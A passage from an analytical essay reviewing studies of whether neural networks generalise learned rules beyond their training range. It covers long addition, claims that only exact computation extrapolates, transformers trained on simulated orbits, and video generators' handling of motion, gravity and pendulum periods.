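If each step were equally reliable at every length, 91.9% accuracy at four digits would imply about 88% at six, but the model scored 51.5%. Its steps therefore became less reliable as the sums grew longer, which fits a method that depends on familiar lengths.

Hu and colleagues got better results by giving models the rule. They put a short program for column addition in the input and trained the models to quote each line as they carried it out. After training on 100 sums of up to five digits, GPT-3.5 got over 95% of 12-digit sums right. Llama-2 got about 90% at nine digits, compared with less than 40% when it only wrote out the columns. The models always chose the right line of the program but sometimes miscopied a list of digits. They seem to have applied the rule unreliably, although Llama-2's accuracy also fell faster than it would have with a steady error rate. The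 models could follow a rule that people had written, but the result doesn't show that they could discover it from examples.

Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when a short program, built only from operations that suit a transformer, solves the task at every length. Ordinary addition is awkward because the model writes the leftmost digit first, and that digit may depend on a carry from the far right of the sum. Writing the digits in reverse order and labelling their positions simplifies the program.

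Wei changed the network itself. Each column has its own cell, which takes input only from its neighbours, and every cell applies the same learned function repeatedly until nothing changes. The network also forces its internal values into a fixed set of states. Rounding each value to the nearest permitted state removes small errors before they can build up. This matters for very long sums, because a system with an error rate of one in a million per digit would get only about 37% of million-digit sums right.

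Wei reports that this network learned addition from sums of up to 16 digits and was then 100% accurate on sums of a million digits. It was also perfectly accurate on longer inputs in parity, where the closest cases are always misleading. If these results hold up, they refute the thesis for this network. Its training covered the individual column steps, but it could not have carried a 1 across thousands of columns by comparing long sums with short ones. However, Wei designed the network to treat every column in the same way, so it had to learn only what happens within a column. He says earlier remedies had let ordinary transformers handle inputs two or three times as long as those in their training data.

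### Whether only exact computation extrapolates

Rocha and colleagues would explain this pattern by saying that a model extrapolates only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. They call this property exactness. A program that correctly calculates a probability of 0.37 is exact in this sense, because the output doesn't have to be a whole number or a yes or no. Rounding a network's output to a definite answer doesn't make the network exact if it merely fits the data.

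Their main argument concerns networks made of flat pieces. If a straight piece of width $h$ joins two points on a curve whose second derivative is $f''$, it can miss the curve by as much as

$$\frac{h^2\,|f''|}{8}.$$

For $x^2$ and pieces half a unit wide, the largest error is 0.0625. Halving the width divides the error by four but never removes it. The error can be too small to notice within the training range, but it grows outside that range and can build up when the output of one fitted step becomes the input to the next. Rocha and colleagues also make an older point about symbols: a network that learns a separate representation for each item has none for an item it has never met, such as the missing number 57.

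Both points are sound, but the general claim is too strong. For example, a circular representation with slightly the wrong frequency still extrapolated much better than no circular representation. In the many tasks with a limited number of possible answers, the computation only has to be accurate enough to score the right one highest. In the example of 100 + 30, the right answer scored 5 and the wrong answer 25 scored about 1.4, so moderate errors in the waves wouldn't change the result. Nanda's network computed its waves only approximately.

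Rocha and colleagues could reply that any network that succeeds like this must have learned a structure equivalent to the rule. But if success is the only evidence for that structure, no result could disprove the claim. It becomes testable when someone can check the structure before seeing whether the network succeeds, as Rocha and colleagues do when they predict from a network's design that it can't continue a curve.

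Exact reasoning also isn't enough by itself. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems that combine neural networks with explicit logic. Suppose that a network has to read three images of digits, and is trained only to make the first two digits add up to the third. It can do this perfectly by reading every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. Rocha and colleagues would not count this as exact, since it doesn't match how the images were produced, but a developer who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. Marra and colleagues suggest that explicit rules may help with unfamiliar combinations if the rules are still valid in the new setting.

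Rocha and colleagues also claim that every known remedy works only because people built the right structure into the model. This is true of Wei's columns and the program that Hu and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5. Li and Webb's plain network is a counterexample, at least on a small scale. Nobody designed it to compare words, yet after training on 10,000 words it answered the swapped test perfectly at every level of bias.

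## Whether models trained on motion learn its laws

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His laws predict where Mars will be next year, but they don't cover a cannonball or a planet that a passing star has knocked off course. Newton's laws do, because they give the force on any body from masses and distances. A neural network trained on positions might predict them Kepler's way, Newton's way or neither way. Researchers have tried to find out which, first with simulated orbits and then with videos.

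### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the planets' positions, encoded as about 20 billion tokens. Each token stood for a strip of space about two million kilometres wide. The transformer's predictions for solar systems outside its training data had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

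They then fine-tuned it to output the force between each planet and the sun, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the transformer's estimates of the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 simulated solar systems and described its estimates with symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One took the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and left out distance altogether. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

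The five formulas show that the transformer's estimates didn't have Newton's form, but they don't show that the transformer contained five laws of gravity. The same fine-tuned network produced all the estimates, and symbolic regression returns a formula even when no short formula fits well. Vafa and colleagues claim only that the network extrapolates *as if* it constructed a different law for each sample.

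The comparison may also be somewhat unfair. The comparison model was given both masses in the formula, whereas the transformer was given only positions. Those reveal little about the planet's mass, because a light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on it. But this doesn't easily explain the poor estimates for our own solar system, because a planet's mass stays the same throughout its orbit and only its distance from the sun changes.

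### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities one could calculate from the state of a solar system, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. The probe checks whether a model has learned a particular world model, meaning a set of states and rules connecting them that its predictions should be consistent with. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

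In a simpler case that shows how the probe works, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can step left, step right or stay. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The researchers take a model that has already learned to predict the walker's next move.

1. They give each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They fine-tune the model on a small set of move sequences, each with the label of its final position.
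3. They record the model's predictions for other sequences.
4. They start again from the original model with new random labels, and repeat this many times.

If the model keeps track of position, "right, right, left" and "right, stay" should get the same prediction under every labelling. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that a sequence $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the model's prediction after fine-tuning on the dataset $D$. The probe measures two probabilities over random sequences and datasets:

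$$\Pr[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')] \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\hat m_D(x)\neq\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')].$$

The first measures whether the model gives the same answer for inputs that share a state, and the second whether it gives different answers for inputs in different states. Both are needed because a model that always answered 1 would do perfectly on the first without distinguishing any states. In effect, the probe measures which inputs a model treats as similar when it learns something new.

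A transformer trained on the walker's moves scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, although its top predicted move was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. For the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces, a transformer trained on a large collection of games scored 0.70 and 0.62. An otherwise identical transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the model more likely to rely on the board's state in new tasks.

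Vafa and colleagues found that the Othello models tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When they fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had pieces in the wrong places but exactly the right set of legal moves. The models had learned similarities that mattered for predicting the next move, and boards in different states can share these.

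For the orbits, they fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the state. It made similar predictions for some orbits in very different states, and different predictions for others in nearly identical states. This is good evidence that what it learned about orbits didn't lead it towards Newtonian mechanics on new tasks. It is weaker evidence about how the original network predicted positions, because a network might compute a useful quantity in a form that fine-tuning on a small dataset doesn't use.

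### Kepler or Newton, depending on the context

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues' *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traced part of the failure to the use of tokens for coordinates. The 7,000 tokens for each coordinate start out as unrelated symbols, so a network has to learn from examples that token 3,500 lies next to token 3,501. In the network that Vafa's team released, the best linear readout of a coordinate from its token's representation had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A circular orbit drawn from these representations came out as four fuzzy clouds. Newton's formula depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such imprecise coordinates.

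In smaller experiments with sine waves, they found that the quality of the map depended on the number of tokens $V$ and the amount of training data $D$ roughly as

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}.$$

Doubling the number of tokens therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

They then dropped the tokens and gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first its errors built up, because each prediction became part of the input for the next, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much better at recovering from its own errors. With the best amount of noise, the network was more accurate than the token version at every training set size they tried.

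But the force still didn't appear clearly inside the network until Liu and colleagues changed the context length, the number of past positions the network receives. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes (weighted sums of the network's internal activity) recovered the size, shape and direction of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998. With a context of two, the probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. The researchers call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

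Two positions are enough to apply Newton's law. If $r_t$ is the position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps and $a(r_t)$ is the acceleration due to gravity, then

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a(r_t)\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the last step in a straight line, and the third bends the path towards the sun. In these units, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has an acceleration of 1, and $\Delta t$ is 0.2, so the third term has a size of 0.04 at each step. A network that receives only two positions cannot extend a longer arc, so it needs something equivalent to the third term.

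A linear probe can recover a quantity from a network even if the network doesn't use that quantity. In these simulations the sun always had the same strength, so the force depended only on the planet's current position, which the network received as input. Two successive positions also determined the whole ellipse. Both descriptions were therefore available to both networks, and each network still encoded the other's quantities with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. To show that the second network predicts using forces, someone would have to alter the encoded force and check that the predicted path bends accordingly, much as Li and Webb altered the encoded pattern in their networks.

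If the second network does use forces, that is partly because its designers tried a context of two, knowing that Newton's law determines the next position from the last two. The longer context gave more accurate predictions, apparently because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise, so a developer who chose the context by accuracy would have ended up with the Keplerian network. But a context of two doesn't specify that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the network had to learn that from the orbits.

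Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that computes forces would do far better in situations outside its training data. They don't report a test of this, and there are plausible cases for and against it. If something knocked a planet off course, the force-computing network, with its context of two positions, would need only two new positions to predict correctly again, while the network with a longer context might keep fitting an ellipse that included the old positions. But if the sun were twice as heavy, the force-computing network couldn't detect the change from two positions and would apply the wrong force at every step. A longer record would at least show the planet turning more sharply than usual.

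Even the Keplerian network may go beyond similarity to past cases. Fitting an ellipse to this planet's positions and continuing it could work for an orbit of any size, whatever orbits the network was trained on. Whether the network can do this for orbits much larger than those is a separate question from whether it encodes forces.

### Moving balls and the nearest training case

Video models have to find positions and speeds in pixels before they can apply any law of motion to them. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video generators learn these laws from simple simulated videos. Each video showed a ball moving sideways at a constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball flying forward and falling. The researchers trained the generators on up to three million videos, gave them the first three frames of a new one, and measured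 the speed of the balls in the frames they produced.

For constant motion at sizes and speeds within the training range, the 310-million-parameter model had an average speed error of 0.012. This was almost as low as possible, since measuring the speed in the true videos gave an error of 0.010. Outside that range, the model's error was 0.427. More data and larger models reduced the error within the range but not outside it.

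A large error doesn't by itself show that a model copies its nearest training case, because drifting to a constant speed would also produce one. Kang and colleagues found more direct evidence of copying. They trained a model on videos of fast balls moving in one direction, plus mirrored copies in which the balls moved the other way. When they gave the model a slow ball, the ball sometimes turned round after the first few frames. None of the training videos showed a slow ball, or a ball in constant motion turning round.

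They interpret this as imitation of similar training cases, which seems plausible, but similarity can't depend on speed and direction alone. If it did, the closest training case to a ball moving slowly to the right would be a ball moving faster to the right, and copying that case would make the slow ball speed up. Three frames of a slow ball look much the same whichever way it is moving, so a model that compared images might match it to a ball moving left.

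The researchers also tested which features count most when a new case is compared with the training examples. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model given a red square could turn it into a ball, which suggests that colour mattered more than shape. In tests of other pairs of features, colour mattered most, followed by size, velocity and shape. This is an unusually concrete answer, at least for these models, to Goodman's question of what counts as similar. But it would be a very bad measure of similarity for predicting motion, because colour plays no part in Newton's laws.

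The models did much better on new combinations of familiar objects. Kang's team made videos of objects falling and colliding, each with four objects from a set of eight, and trained the models on 60 of the 70 possible combinations. As the team increased the training data from 600,000 videos to six million, the share of generated videos that were physically implausible fell from 67% to 10% for the other ten combinations. The models could apparently reuse familiar interactions in new arrangements, even though they couldn't continue a simple motion at an unfamiliar speed.

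This is the clearest evidence for the thesis among the studies of motion, partly because the researchers controlled all the videos used to train the generators. But each model was trained on only a narrow range of simple motions. Those videos fitted both "every ball keeps its speed" and "every ball moves at a speed in the usual range", and the networks evidently lacked the bias needed to learn the first rule instead of the second. A model already trained on a wide variety of videos might have that bias.

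### Asking released generators for a different gravity

In September 2026, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, tested whether nearest-case imitation also explains the errors of three released generators, LTX-Video, CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter. They asked for a particular value of a physical quantity in the text prompt, such as a gravity of 5 m/s², tracked the object in the resulting video and worked out which value its motion followed. They wrote the two usual explanations of failure as formulas, where $\theta$ is the requested value and $\hat\theta$ is the value in the video:

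$$\text{default: } \hat\theta = \alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta_0, \qquad \text{nearest case: } \hat\theta = \min(\theta,\theta_{\text{edge}}).$$

Suppose a video generator is trained on videos with gravity up to 15 m/s² and is then asked for a video with gravity of 25 m/s². A generator that imitates the nearest case will produce 15 m/s², while one that defaults entirely to earth's gravity will produce 9.8 m/s².

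Neither formula predicted the results. CogVideoX builds each video from random noise, which is fixed by a number called the seed. It gave a gravity of about 11.4 with one seed and about 7.1 with another, almost regardless of the request. Of the 18 combinations of generator and physical quantity, eight produced enough usable videos to compare the explanations. Both formulas failed on all eight, and on five of them the seed clearly determined the value. Faulty tracking can't explain this, because the same procedure recovered the right values almost exactly from simulated videos.

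These results don't refute Kang's account of Kang's own models. Khanbayov and Kurban didn't have the generators' training data, so they had to guess what range of motion it covered. They also gave most of their instructions in words, whereas Kang's models were given three frames of motion. A generator may be able to continue a fall shown in frames but fail to turn "gravity as on Jupiter" into a faster one. But DynamiCrafter did no better with two frames that implied the gravity than with words, since the object hardly fell.

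The study has other limits. Ten of the 18 combinations produced no trackable motion, the generators were not the latest, and only one combination had enough data to establish that the request had a near-zero effect. The study does show that a wrong answer need not come from the nearest case. A seed might select one of several motions that were common in training, which would be closer to repeating familiar motions than to applying a law, but nobody has traced the values back to training videos.

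*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in ten generators, most of them newer. The rank correlation between requested and recovered gravity was between −0.13 and 0.16, compared with 0.77 for physically correct videos. MiniMax-H3, the generator with the smallest gravity error, produced 11.8 m/s² in one video that should have shown the moon's 1.62. The study used only one seed, so its results can't show whether the seed determined the value.

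One generator was fine-tuned on simulated videos of 16 kinds of interaction, such as sliding books and falling dominoes, and tested on four others. On those four, its typical error in gravity fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, depending on the version, and its error in speed fell from 93% to between 13% and 16%. But the four new interactions used the same objects and the same ranges of gravity, friction and speed, so the generator succeeded on new combinations, which isn't evidence that it could go outside those ranges.

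### A pendulum law without a physics loss

Some developers add a physics loss to training, which penalises a model for violating a known equation. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (November 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested what models learn without one. They further trained six pretrained video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a hanging lamp as an earthquake shakes the ceiling. The generators received the ceiling's motion and had to predict the lamp's. Before this extra training, none produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

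The most interesting test concerns how long a swing takes. For small swings the period is nearly the same whatever their size, but larger ones take longer, because the force that pulls the lamp back grows more slowly than the angle. If someone releases the lamp from an angle $\theta_0$, in radians, the period is

$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \cdots\right),$$

where $T_n$ is the period of a very small swing. Going from 10° to 60° lengthens the period by 7.1%. This effect barely shows in the training videos. Over the two-second windows used in training, the nonlinear part of the motion made up 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement, and it came mostly from the 1% of windows in which the lamp swung beyond 45°.

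After seeing two seconds of a true swing, five of the six generators correctly made larger swings take longer. Li, Wang and colleagues then replaced those two seconds with an artificial swing that ended in the same position but whose period did not depend on its size. The generators still lengthened the period by nearly as much as before, so they had not simply continued the rhythm they had just seen.

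This is good evidence that the generators learned how the period depends on the size of the swing. But training included some large swings, so it shows learning from rare cases rather than extrapolation. The lamp's length is a better test of extrapolation, because the training lamps had equivalent lengths (the lengths that set their natural periods) of 0.81 to 1.51 metres and the test lamps ranged from 0.70 to 1.76. A lamp of 1.76 metres has a small-swing period of about 2.66 seconds, whereas a generator that imitated the nearest training length would give it about 2.47.

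For the shortest and longest lamps, three generators always produced periods that implied lengths outside the training range, on the correct side, and a fourth did so in at least 33 of 36 cases. The best generator, Wan, had a median error in length of at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away. These lamps were only slightly outside the training range, but generators that imitated the nearest training case would have produced periods implying lengths within that range, which these four rarely did.

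The generators also responded to changes that no earthquake in training included. When the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the shaking halfway through a video, the lamp in Wan's videos followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases. In scenes with two or three hanging objects, each object swung at its own period, although every training video had only one hanging object.

The generators took the period from the picture, not from the lamp length that the researchers also supplied as a number. When that number was wrong, the periods still matched the lamp in the picture. This may help explain why other generators can produce reasonable motion while ignoring a requested gravity. But the training examples here always paired each lamp with its correct length, so nothing in them favoured the number over the picture.

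Most of the generators failed when they weren't given two seconds of motion to start from. Given a single picture of a lamp held at 60°, Hunyuan left it suspended there. Only Wan reproduced the lengthening of the period from a single picture, with three of four random seeds. Li, Wang and colleagues argue that applying a law requires a starting state, and that a generator may have learned the law but fail to infer from the picture that the lamp is at rest and about to fall. Hunyuan's success after two seconds of motion supports this. A single wrong video is therefore weak evidence that a generator hasn't learned the law.

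Models learned some laws poorly. One example is a version of Wan trained to predict how a block rocks on the floor during an earthquake. A real block loses speed each time it hits the floor, but in the generated videos the loss was only 0.31 of what it should have been. Supplying true starting frames did not fix this. An impact is over almost at once, so it leaves less for a model to learn from than the lengthening of the period, which acts throughout every large swing.

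### Where the pendulum law came from

Li, Wang and colleagues count a generator as having learned a law if its videos obey that law in new cases, regardless of how it computes them. By that standard, five generators learned how a pendulum's period depends on the size of its swing, and at least four did more than imitate the training example closest in length. The study doesn't show how the generators calculate the motion. A generator could use something like the pendulum equation, or it could have learned a smooth relation between how long a lamp looks and how slowly it swings, and extended it slightly beyond the training lengths. Testing lamps three or four times as long as those in training would help to distinguish these possibilities.

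No one gave the generators the equation, but their design still shaped what they could learn. They worked in two-second windows, about the length of one swing, and had to get the lamp's position and speed from the end of the previous window. This resembles the short context that made Liu's network Newtonian. It can't fully explain Wan's extrapolation, because two models the researchers trained from scratch on the same lamp videos extrapolated less well. On familiar kinds of cases, these models had about half Wan's error, and they too learned that larger swings take longer. But for the shortest and longest lamps, they produced lengths outside the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases, while Wan did so in all 36. When a scene had three objects, they merged them into one in the middle.

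So the lamp videos were enough to teach the law for familiar lamps, but applying it to unfamiliar ones depended on pretraining. Pretraining probably also explains much of the difference from Kang's results, since Kang's generators had no earlier training in how things move. Pretraining on a huge variety of videos may give a model a general bias towards treating objects as separate things with their own motions. The pretraining videos may also have included swinging objects of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, in which case those lengths were missing only from the lamp videos, and the generators were partly drawing on cases from pretraining.
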